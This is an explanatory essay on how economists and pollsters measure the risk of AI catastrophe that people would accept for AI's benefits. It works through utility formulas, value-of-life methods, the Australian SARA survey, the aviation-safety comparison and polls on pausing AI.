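# Measuring how much risk of AI catastrophe people would accept for AI's benefits

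## What it means to measure an acceptable risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring great wealth and longer lives, but it may also cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have tried to measure how much of this risk people would accept for the benefits. Their answers differ widely, partly because they asked different questions.

In a 2025 survey, University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians whether they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a world in which AI solves climate change and people live 20 years longer. Half said they would not, as Noetel reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

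An offer of this kind has a clear answer only if it specifies the probability, the catastrophe, the benefits, and what happens if the person refuses. The word "catastrophe" alone can mean anything from mass death to human extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) avoids this ambiguity in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with a thought experiment he calls the Oppenheimer Question, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones also offers a different benefit, faster growth instead of added years of life and a repaired climate, so there is no reason to expect the same figure from both questions.

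Researchers tend to say least about what happens if people refuse the risk. The Australian team also asked about a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and 80% were in favour, which means giving up ten years of benefits. Someone who refuses the 1% gamble may be giving up the benefits for good, or may be assuming that a safer version will come later. Unless the question specifies which, two people with the same preferences can answer it differently.

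### The highest risk a person would take

The acceptable risk, written p*, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person still prefers having the AI benefits to going without them. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls much the same number the "Faust parameter", a name it credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It is easy to confuse this preference with p(doom), a person's belief about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and would tolerate 20% should accept AI, while someone who puts it at 2% but would tolerate only 1% should reject it.

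Economists define p* by an indifference condition. Give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is in the person's own eyes, and suppose that the person judges a gamble by its average utility, weighted by the probabilities. At p* the gamble is worth exactly as much as the refusal:

U(no AI) = (1 − p*) × U(AI goes well) + p* × U(catastrophe)

Rearranging gives

p* = [U(AI goes well) − U(no AI)] / [U(AI goes well) − U(catastrophe)]

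The numerator is what the person stands to gain, and the denominator is the difference in utility between the best outcome and the worst. If death is assigned a utility of zero, as in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the formula simplifies to p* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI goes well).

In a simple case, utility is the number of years a person has left. A woman with 40 years left would have 60 if AI went well, and would die immediately in a catastrophe, so her p* is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. With the same 20-year gain, her p* would be 25% if she had 60 years left and 67% if she had only ten, because the gain would then triple her remaining time.

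These figures are far above the 1% that half of the Australians refused. Concern for other people now alive does not by itself lower the woman's p*, because they would also gain 20 years, so the numerator and denominator grow in proportion. Population size cancels out of Jones's simplest model for the same reason. Her p* falls if she thinks extinction destroys something beyond the lives of people now alive, such as every later generation. To bring it down to 1%, she would have to rate the catastrophe as bad as losing another 1,940 years on top of her own 40. She might also doubt that she would get the 20 years, or the survey respondents may not have been weighing gains against losses in this way at all. The choice of utilities matters as much in the models. For the same 10% growth, Jones's cutoffs range from about 2% to 35%, depending on how quickly he assumes extra consumption loses its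 value.

A yes or no to one offer shows only whether p* is above or below the probability offered. A person who refuses at 1% has a p* below 1%, which could be 0.9% or one in a billion. To find p* itself, researchers must vary the probability or ask for it outright.

### Putting a price on risk

Economists more often measure attitudes to risk in money. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask both how much existential risk (a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. The planner acts for all humankind, so the results describe what would be best for people in general, not what any individual would choose.

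Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) prefers WTP as a measure of a policy's value because it captures how people trade wealth against the benefit. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk or losing a benefit. The economist Richard Carson and colleagues explain in *Contingent Valuation* that the right measure depends on who holds the relevant right. WTA applies if the public has a right to a world without the AI risk, because developers would then owe it compensation. WTP applies if developers have a right to build, because the public would then have to pay them to stop. The choice matters because WTA is usually larger. A question about p* resembles a WTA question, except that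 the compensation is wealth and years of life instead of cash.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, expressed per death avoided. EPA's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example, in which each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the coming year. The group could then expect one fewer death, and its members would pay a total of $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in their risk gives the same figure: $100 / 0.00001 = $10 million. Nobody in the example has offered $10 million to save a particular person or agreed to die for that sum.

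Most of the evidence comes from the labour market, where dangerous jobs tend to pay more. The EPA long valued a statistical life at $7.4 million (in 2006 dollars), based on 26 studies. Of these, 21 compared wages with risks at work and five used surveys.

Jones applies this rate to AI. If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. This assumes that the rate holds when the risk is a thousand times larger than in the textbook example. EPA describes its regulations as reducing risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. At a 10% risk, the same rate implies a payment of $1 million, which most households could not make, so WTP must at some point rise less than proportionally with risk. The compensation people would demand for accepting a risk is not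 limited by their means, and many would not accept any sum for certain death. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* contrasts certain death with small risks by noting that society disapproves of suicide but accepts a driver's decision to buy a compact car when a larger one would be safer.

A separate difficulty arises when the risk is shared. If the 100,000 people instead faced a single event, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that would kill them all, each person's chance of dying would be the same as before. The expected number of deaths would still be one, and the standard calculation would still give $10 million. But there would be no deaths in nearly every year, and a very small chance of losing the whole town. Wages in risky jobs are not evidence of whether people regard the two situations as equal, because workers choose among risks that fall mostly on themselves. Jones's model treats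 them as equal, though he acknowledges that many people instinctively consider the shared risk worse, which would make the acceptable risk lower.

Altruism also matters, since people are often willing to pay more when a measure protects others as well. The EPA Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, agreed that people may value public and private risk reductions differently, but it found too little evidence to support an adjustment and recommended pooling both kinds of estimate. The type of death may matter too. EPA (2024) notes in an appendix to its guidelines that a VSL would ideally come from the population a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces, but analysts use existing values because they lack the time and money to produce new ones. Those values come from settings that differ much more from AI risk than from the risk at a waste site.

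### How surveys put the question

When there is no market in which to observe people's choices, researchers use surveys to ask what they would choose. The answers are called stated preferences, and the surveys can take several forms.

In contingent valuation, as the OECD defines it, researchers describe one change and ask people directly for their WTP or WTA. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, an early argument for the approach, describes a ballot on which each household writes the most it would pay for a safety programme, after learning how the programme would affect its members and the people they care about. Many later surveys instead ask respondents to vote for or against the change at a stated cost. The cost varies between respondents, so the share of yes votes at each cost shows how WTP varies across the population. The same design works for p* if the researcher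 varies the probability of catastrophe. Splitting a sample among risks of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with the benefits held fixed, would show how much acceptance falls at each step.

Contingent valuation treats a good such as a beach as a whole, while a choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes that can each take several levels, according to a guide to these methods from MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project. For AI, one option might combine a 2% risk of catastrophe with 20 extra years of life, and another a 0.5% risk with five extra years. Respondents make a series of such choices, and the analyst estimates the weights on each attribute that best explain them. If a person's choices fit the rule "value = b × years gained − a × percentage points of risk", then one more year makes up for b/a percentage points of added risk. With a = 2 and b = 0.2, that is 0.1 percentage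 points per year. A choice experiment can therefore estimate how much added risk people would accept for each benefit, which a single yes-or-no question about a fixed bundle cannot do.

Risk-risk questions ask people to trade one risk against another, rather than against money. A respondent might choose between two towns, one with more road deaths and the other with more cancer deaths. The researcher then changes one of the numbers until the respondent finds the towns equally good. If 20 extra road deaths balance ten extra cancer deaths, the respondent weighs a cancer death about twice as heavily as a road death. An AI version would set the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe against the chance of dying from a disease that AI could cure. Respondents would avoid the strange task of pricing their own survival, but they would still have to compare small probabilities, which many people find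 hard.

Unfamiliarity is a problem in all three formats. The MARBEFES guide, which covers goods such as beaches, warns that respondents may give inaccurate values for things they do not know or understand. The problem is probably worse for extinction risk, because few people have thought about how much of it they would trade for anything.

### "How safe is safe enough?"

The dispute over whether to infer acceptable risk from people's behavior or to ask them about it is older than AI. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics would reveal what it tolerates. Starr's data suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube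 of the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to the same data and found a much less consistent pattern. Risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, and the involuntary curve was based on three usable points. They also objected that accident records measure actual risks, while people make decisions based on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. Their criticism seems right, and it applies beyond Starr's curves, because people may put up with a danger without knowing about it or having any say in it.

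In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. Their participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable*, with 83 Americans recruited online and wording close to the original. Participants who thought an activity too dangerous wrote how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier wrote how many times riskier. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task". The 1978 participants found most current risks too high, and the risks they called acceptable rose with the benefits they saw. Their perceptions of risk followed two broad dimensions, dread, which goes with catastrophic and fatal outcomes,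 and the unknown, which goes with new and poorly understood hazards. The 2016 study found the same two dimensions, with dread counting for more. An AI catastrophe would score high on both, so there is some reason to expect people to demand more safety from AI than expected deaths alone would suggest.

Starr's method is of little use for AI, because no society has lived with the technology long enough to correct its mistakes, and extinction would leave nobody to correct them. Some researchers, including the Australian team, therefore ask people directly what risk they would take. Pollsters ask whether AI companies should pause or slow down, which gives some indication of people's tolerance for risk but not a probability they would accept. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, uses economic models in which the acceptable risk depends on how much people value consumption and staying alive. Others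 would compare the lives a catastrophe would take with those AI might save. Some critics distrust the survey numbers altogether because they think people asked about such a remote choice make up an answer on the spot.

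## Asking people directly what risk they would take

An AI catastrophe would mostly kill people who had no part in building AI, which is the simplest reason to ask them how much risk they would accept. Forecasters may know more about how likely a disaster is, and economists about the benefits of faster growth, but neither has special knowledge of how much a retired teacher wants another 20 years of life, or how much she minds a small chance that her grandchildren will not grow up.

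If people aren't asked what risk of AI catastrophe they would accept, someone else decides for them. Growiec and Prettner warn that when a few individuals choose on everyone's behalf, their own preferences override society's. Economists who calculate an acceptable risk impose less of their own judgment, but they still have to assume a utility function for people, and changing that assumption alone moved Jones's cutoff from about 2% to 35%. A direct question doesn't require this assumption. If someone turns down a 1% risk, the highest risk she would accept (her p*) is below 1%, whatever her utility function.

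A respondent can also take account of things that a model omits unless the modeller adds them. Growiec and Prettner model the risk of extinction like each person's own risk of dying, but they doubt that people see the two alike. Someone who dies may leave children behind, which can't happen if humanity goes extinct. They also cite Robson and Samuelson (2010), who argue that natural selection favours more caution about a risk that strikes everyone at once than about an equal risk that strikes people separately. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an extra aversion to extinction would act like an addition to the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down the future, so they try several values of that rate. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which value is right. A respondent who dreads extinction more than her own death can just refuse a risk that she would otherwise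 have taken.

### The Australian survey

The 1% gamble and the ten-year delay described earlier come from the University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025. SARA appears to be the only survey of the general public, in any country, to offer people a stated probability of AI catastrophe together with a stated benefit. The university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025. Four of the results that Noetel reports are relevant to acceptable risk.

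| What the 933 respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of catastrophe, in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would refuse |
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| AI at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect it |

The same respondents were wary of AI in other ways. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

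Other Australian polls suggest that the pessimism of SARA's respondents is common. The Lowy Institute's *artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% of Australians hold this view, 12 points more than in 2024. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message poll of 3,543 adults in which 65% agreed that AI creates more problems than it solves, up from 57% in 2023. But neither pollster named a probability, so we cannot estimate p* from their results. A person who thinks that the risks outweigh the benefits has an acceptable risk below the risk she perceives, which could be anything from 0.1% to 30%.

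### What it means to refuse a 1% risk

If half of a population refuses a gamble at 1% and half accepts it, the median p* is about 1%. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring an acceptable risk for AI. The estimate applies to one set of benefits in one country, and Noetel does not define the catastrophe when reporting the result.

Sampling error is the smallest problem. With 933 people drawn at random, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, and any weighting of the sample would widen it somewhat. Undecided respondents could matter more, because Noetel gives only the share who would not accept the risk, and some of the rest may have had no opinion. If 15% had no opinion, only 35% accepted the risk, and the median acceptable risk among people with an opinion would be below 1%.

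Researchers also learn very little about the shape of a distribution from one point on it. In one country, everyone's p* might lie between 0.5% and 2%, while in another, half the people might refuse any risk and the other half accept up to 30%. A 1% gamble could split both countries evenly. If engineers then reduced the risk to 0.1%, everyone in the first country would accept AI, and at 10% nobody there would, but the second country would stay evenly split at either level. A government would therefore need to know the shape of the distribution to predict whether better safety work would win public consent.

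Some people may also not want the benefits. The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes cheap online polls of Americans, each with a few hundred respondents. Only 51% of respondents favoured literal post-scarcity, a world in which nobody lacks material goods, even though the poll attached no risk of extinction to it. One reader suggested that people distrust an offer that sounds too good to be true. Another thought that many people get their sense of meaning from work and would not want it to become optional. The difference matters for p*, because people who would dislike the world on offer are giving a genuine preference, while people who don't believe the offer are not really answering the question.

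Someone who sees no gain in AI going well has a p* of zero and will refuse a one-in-a-billion risk as readily as a 1% risk, so researchers can't infer her attitude to risk from her refusal. SARA's bundle sounds more appealing than the end of work, but the appeal of extra years of life also depends on what they would be like. Readers of the LessWrong post compared several surveys and noticed that more people seemed to want very long lives when the question guaranteed good health. Respondents who heard "20 years longer" may have pictured 20 more years at age 45 or 20 years in a nursing home.

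A simple check would be to offer some respondents the same bundle at no risk. Suppose 20% still declined. Then 30 percentage points of the 50% refusal rate at 1% risk would come from people who wanted the benefits but thought the danger too high. They would be 37.5% of the 80% who wanted the benefits, so the median p* in that group would be above 1%, possibly far above it.

Respondents may also replace the stated 1% with a figure of their own. In Roy Morgan's poll, only 25% of Australians thought that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, so some people will have thought 1% was too high. Others, who distrust the companies, will have thought the risk was understated to promote AI.

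### What support for a delay implies

The ten-year delay is a different kind of offer, because AI arrives in either case. Write G for the utility of AI going well now, C for the utility of a catastrophe, and d for the utility a person would lose by waiting ten years. Going ahead now is worth 0.95G + 0.05C. Waiting is worth 0.995(G − d) + 0.005C. Waiting is therefore better when

0.995 × d < 0.045 × (G − C)

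or, roughly, when d is less than 4.5% of the distance between the best outcome and the worst. In everyday terms, 80% of respondents thought that ten years of AI's benefits were worth less than 4.5 percentage points of risk. The calculation slightly understates the case for waiting, because a catastrophe that comes ten years later at least leaves people the ten years.

Support for the delay is compatible with a high p*, so it doesn't necessarily show that people tolerate very little risk. The woman in the earlier example has 40 years left, and her p* is 33% if she counts only years of life. Suppose she has a 5% chance of dying within the next decade. If she survives it, she still gets her 20 extra years, so she loses only one year on average by waiting (5% of 20). She would give up as much as about 2.7 years for the reduction in risk, so she should support the delay. A man with ten years left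 should oppose it, since he would probably die before AI could help him. If respondents reason this way, support should fall steeply among the oldest. If it doesn't fall, that would suggest they are thinking of their children, or of something other than years.

A 50-year delay is more revealing, because most adults alive today would not live to see the benefits. For the woman with 40 years left, it is equivalent to never having AI. She would have 40 years for certain if she waited and an average of 57 if AI went ahead at a 5% risk, so by this calculation she should vote against the delay. Most of SARA's respondents supported it. Either their acceptable risk is far below hers, or they care a great deal about people who will be alive after they die. Noetel does not say how large the majority was, or whether the longer delay reduced the risk by the same amount.

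If respondents had the same benefits and the same catastrophe in mind throughout, their answers to the gamble can be checked against their answers about the delays. By the definition of p*, a person values all of AI's benefits at p* of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. If her p* is below about 4.5%, she would lose less by giving up the benefits for good than she would gain from the delay, so she should favour a delay of any length. Everyone who refused the 1% gamble should therefore have supported both delays. They are half the sample and alone would bring support for a 50-year delay close to a majority, which is about what SARA's researchers found.

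At least 30 of the 80 percentage points of support for the ten-year delay must come from the other half of the sample, who did not turn down the 1% gamble. Anyone who opposed the delay thinks ten years of benefits are worth more than 4.5 points of risk, so their p* must be above 4.5%. At most 20% of the sample opposed it, or fewer if some were undecided.

On these assumptions, half of Australians have a p* below 1%, perhaps a fifth have one above 4.5%, and the remaining three in ten are somewhere above 1%. The reported results don't determine the distribution any more precisely. The figures are consistent with each other, which they might not have been if people had answered at random. But general dislike of AI would produce much the same pattern, since people who dislike AI will refuse the gamble and welcome the delay without weighing any probabilities. Separate experiments test whether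 answers change when researchers change the numbers.

### Is AI 4,000 times too dangerous?

SARA's most widely advertised finding is the ratio of the risk from AI to the risk of flying. Noetel notes that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, and that the risk of death on a flight is 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He says the risk from AI is 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. The forecasters, who have good records in prediction tournaments, estimate a 2% to 12% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

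The aviation figures are consistent if passengers make about 4.5 billion trips a year. Noetel doesn't show how he calculated the AI side of the ratio, but he compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which is five aircraft carrying about 330 people each. So the ratio seems to compare deaths per year.

Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year would add up to 45 million, or 0.55% of a world population of 8.2 billion. A 2% chance of catastrophe has the same expected toll if the catastrophe kills, on average, a little over a quarter of humanity. One example is a 0.4% chance that everyone dies and a 1.6% chance that a tenth of people do.

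The figure of 30,000 corresponds to an expected loss of about 4% of humanity. *AI Risk Surveys*, a catalogue of expert opinion by the research group AI Impacts, includes an early press report that the median AI expert in one survey gave a 3.9% chance of a catastrophe that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. This estimate would make AI about 28,000 times as deadly as flying, and it may or may not be the basis for Noetel's claim. AI Impacts had doubts about the quality of the sample, partly because the organisers had invited an AI Impacts contributor as an AI expert even though he was not one.

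A different calculation also gives 4,000. Someone who took two flights a year until 2100 would take 150 flights and have about a 1-in-200,000 chance of dying on one of them. A 2% risk of death is 4,000 times that. The result depends on how often the person flies, as the table shows for the forecasters' lowest figure. The table's first three rows assume that a catastrophe would kill the person.

| What is compared | Aviation | AI, at 2% by 2100 | Ratio |
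|---|---|---|---|
| One flight, against the whole period to 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| A person who flies twice a year until 2100 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50 | 4,000 |
| A person who flies 100 times a year until 2100 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 50 | 80 |
| Deaths a year worldwide, if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 150 | 219,000 | about 1,500 |
| Deaths a year worldwide, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 150 | 2.2 million | about 15,000 |

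Comparing a risk per flight with a risk by 2100 requires choosing how many flights to count, or converting both into deaths over the same period. The comparison is then legitimate, but the answer can be 80 or 15,000 depending on those choices. AI comes out as much more dangerous than flying in every row, so Noetel is right about the direction, but the figure of 4,000 is not very informative by itself.

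The aviation answer also probably does not measure what the public will tolerate. Applied literally to extinction, the aviation standard would permit 150 expected deaths a year, or 11,250 by 2100, equivalent to a 1-in-730,000 chance that everyone dies. A 1% risk is about 7,000 times larger. Yet 94% of the sample expected aviation-grade safety and only half refused the 1% gamble, so at least 44% expected aviation-grade safety but did not refuse the gamble. At least one of their two answers cannot have been the highest risk they would accept.

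The most likely explanation is that respondents, as Noetel describes it, gave up nothing by expecting AI to be as safe as an airliner. Most people would expect the same of lifts or prescription drugs. Fischhoff's participants in 1978 were in a similar position when they wrote down how many times safer an activity ought to be. The wording may also have made respondents think of ordinary products for which an airline standard makes good sense, such as a medical chatbot or a driverless car, rather than a single event that could kill billions.

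The 1% gamble is better evidence for Noetel's conclusion that AI is riskier than the public will tolerate. He cites estimates of catastrophic risk from AI researchers and company chief executives that range from 2% to 25%. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk. If the experts and the respondents had the same sort of catastrophe in mind, the experts' estimates are between two and 25 times the median acceptable risk. This gap is much smaller than a factor of 4,000 and much easier to defend.

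### Surveys that come close

Other researchers have asked people about some of the components of p* without combining them. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), participants used a 0–100% slider to estimate how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two", then rated how serious extinction would be for society, from negligible to catastrophic. Later they chose among accelerating AI progress, keeping its current rate, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely.

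The slider and the choice of pace could in principle put limits on each person's p*. Someone who puts extinction at 10% and wants progress to continue at its current rate seems to accept a 10% risk for whatever benefits she expects, while someone who gives the same figure and wants an indefinite pause seems not to. But nobody told the participants what the benefits were, so two people who tolerate a 10% risk may expect very different benefits. Choosing to slow down is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the risk is too high or that it is acceptable but worth reducing. The slider started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point, so participants could not record a risk of 0.1%, and those who skipped the slider would look the same as those who thought extinction impossible.

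The polls in *my hobby running deranged surveys* included a blunter question about whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. Only 6% of respondents thought so, and 75% called it a bad idea. For AI that repeatedly improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against. Many AI researchers would expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, so the difference may reflect the wording more than any judgement of the danger. Neither question specified odds or benefits, so someone who opposed building the AI could have almost any p*.

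An online vote shows how a fuller question might look. Visitors read that experts know how to build superintelligence and will build it only if a majority of the world votes yes. In the scenario, building it brings a 90% chance of a utopia in which medicine has cured every disease, people live as long as they like, and everyone has more wealth than today's richest person. There is a 10% chance that every human dies. This wording is more exact than "catastrophe" and makes clear who decides. But it leaves open whether a no vote is final or voters could try again in 20 years with a safer design.

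The size of the benefit also matters. If the woman with 40 years left expected to live for 1,000 years in the utopia, and cared only about years, her p* would be 96%, and a 10% risk would seem well worth taking. Visitors to the page also read that leading researchers and executives have put the existential risk at around 10% to 20%, which may make a 10% chance of extinction seem more normal. The tally cannot be used to estimate public opinion, because people chose whether to vote.

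## What polls on pausing or slowing AI reveal

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI much more often than about acceptable risk, and most respondents want slower development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, American adults chose which of four options came closest to their view of what US AI companies should do. Of these adults, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers the broadcaster's own poll from the same month, reports a similar main finding, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

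The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC also jointly polled 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The share varies with the pollster and the people surveyed. In another September poll, described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

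The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

British opinion seems similar. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries and found that the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States. A September headline from the polling company YouGov, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that concern in Britain is still growing.

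Campaigners can reasonably argue that these results already show a low tolerance for risk, because someone who would accept a sizeable risk for AI's benefits has little reason to delay them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would also require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, US voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative the pollsters compared them with.

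Critics usually object that respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause in a survey, so their answers may reflect only a general unease about AI.

### What support for a pause implies

A person who supports a pause, if she has thought it through, believes that the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it delays. Suppose she thinks a pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by r, and that waiting would cost her a fraction f of everything she stands to gain from AI. Using G and C again for her utilities if AI goes well and if there is a catastrophe, the reduction in risk is worth r × (G − C) to her. The delay costs her f × [G − U(no AI)]. She should support the pause when

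r × (G − C) > f × [G − U(no AI)]

Her p* is [G − U(no AI)] / (G − C), so dividing both sides by f × (G − C) gives

p* < r / f

This is approximate, because a catastrophe would destroy some of the delayed benefits anyway. But it shows that a pollster learns from a yes answer one inequality with three unknowns. The pollster hasn't specified r or f, and respondents may have very different values in mind.

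| What a supporter believes about the pause | Benefits lost (f) | Risk removed (r) | What her support implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is short and makes AI much safer | 1% | 2 points | Nothing, since r / f is 200% |
| It is short and makes AI slightly safer | 1% | 0.2 points | p* is below 20% |
| It lasts decades and makes AI much safer | 50% | 5 points | p* is below 10% |
| It never ends | 100% | 1 point | p* is below 1% |

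The first and the last person both count as supporters of a pause, even though the first might accept a 50% risk of extinction if the only alternative were no AI at all, and the last would refuse the gamble that half of the Australians refused.

Quinnipiac's "stop" option leaves f especially uncertain because the stop lasts until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful AI. A respondent could take that to mean three months or forever. The Future of Life Institute's condition, that safety be proven, could take even longer to meet. The Australian survey was more informative on this point because its researchers specified both the length of the delay and the reduction in risk.

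Opposition is just as hard to interpret. It implies that p* is above r / f, but r may be zero for someone who expects other countries to keep developing AI anyway. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. A voter who agrees could oppose a pause even if she would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits.

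The inequality also assumes that people want a pause because they fear catastrophe. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He could sensibly want AI to slow down whatever he thinks about extinction, so his answer wouldn't show how much of that risk he would accept.

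### Is slower AI a cost?

The best evidence that people would give something up for safety is that 86% support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." But mentioning slower development seems to have had little effect. In the same poll, 91% called it important to establish guardrails for AI, in answer to a question that mentioned no downside. The two questions differ in other ways, so the five-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the added phrase. Still, the gap would probably have been larger if respondents had seen slower development as a serious sacrifice.

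A likelier explanation is that many respondents don't see slower AI as a sacrifice. In a Quinnipiac University Poll question about day-to-day life, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. To someone who expects more harm, "even if it slows down AI development" may sound like another argument in favour. Her f is zero or negative, so her support is compatible with any attitude to risk.

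An older poll of 2,444 American adults, conducted by the think tank Rethink Priorities in April 2023, supports the same conclusion. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimate that 51% of the population supported a pause on some AI research, although 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. These figures imply that at least 23% supported a pause without worrying much. That can be reasonable, just as people insure their houses without worrying much about fires. But it does suggest that many supporters thought they would give up little by pausing.

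If people cared only about how long they would live, older people would be less willing to wait for AI's benefits, but Elsey and Moss found the most support for a pause in the oldest age bracket. Older respondents were also less likely to think that AI might cause extinction, so they saw less risk to avoid. Even an 80-year-old would lose very little from a pause of a few months, which may explain why support didn't fall with age, but not why it rose. It may have risen simply because older people liked AI less.

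Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect more than mood. Support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm from AI and among those who thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found a stronger preference for safety among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. We would expect these correlations if people weighed risks against benefits, though general dislike of AI could also produce them.

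One result in the Bryson Gillette survey helps separate the two explanations. Respondents judged whether various possible harms were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Across the whole sample, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, and only slightly fewer, 61%, said the same of a transformation of human society and values, even though extinction is a much more severe outcome.

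The researchers also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Extinction led by 79% to 66% among the 24% with high scores, but trailed by 48% to 50% among the 15% with low scores. High scorers seem to have been reacting to the particular harm, while low scorers may have been reacting to AI in general. The researchers did not ask how strong each reason was compared with the others, so even the high scorers' answers are far from a weighing of risks.

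### The wording comparison of 2023

The 2023 open letter prompted two organisations to ask Americans about pausing AI, within weeks of each other and in slightly different words. YouGov asked three versions of the question, and 58% to 61% of respondents supported a pause while 19% to 23% opposed it. In at least one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter.

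Elsey and Moss suspected that such wording might create a demand effect, in which respondents pick up on the answer the pollster seems to want. In their version, they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed and briefly described the contrary view of others. With this wording, they estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

This is a framing effect if people responded to how the proposal was presented rather than to the proposal itself. The support of 1,000 experts may suggest to respondents that sensible people favour a pause. It is also real information, and a respondent who knows little about AI could reasonably give it some weight.

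The fall in support didn't come only from people moving to a neutral answer. Among those who took a side, about 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 74% in the YouGov version that included a short statement of opposition (60% support, 21% oppose). Support in that version was no lower than in the other YouGov versions, so the counterargument was probably not the main cause of the difference between the two polls.

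The wording may also have hardly mattered. The two polls used different samples, and Elsey and Moss only suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the gap. Their report also compares two polls on whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% opposed in January 2023. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later and estimated 70% and 21%. Since support differed by 15 points between two nearly identical questions, a gap of seven to ten points between two different questions is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

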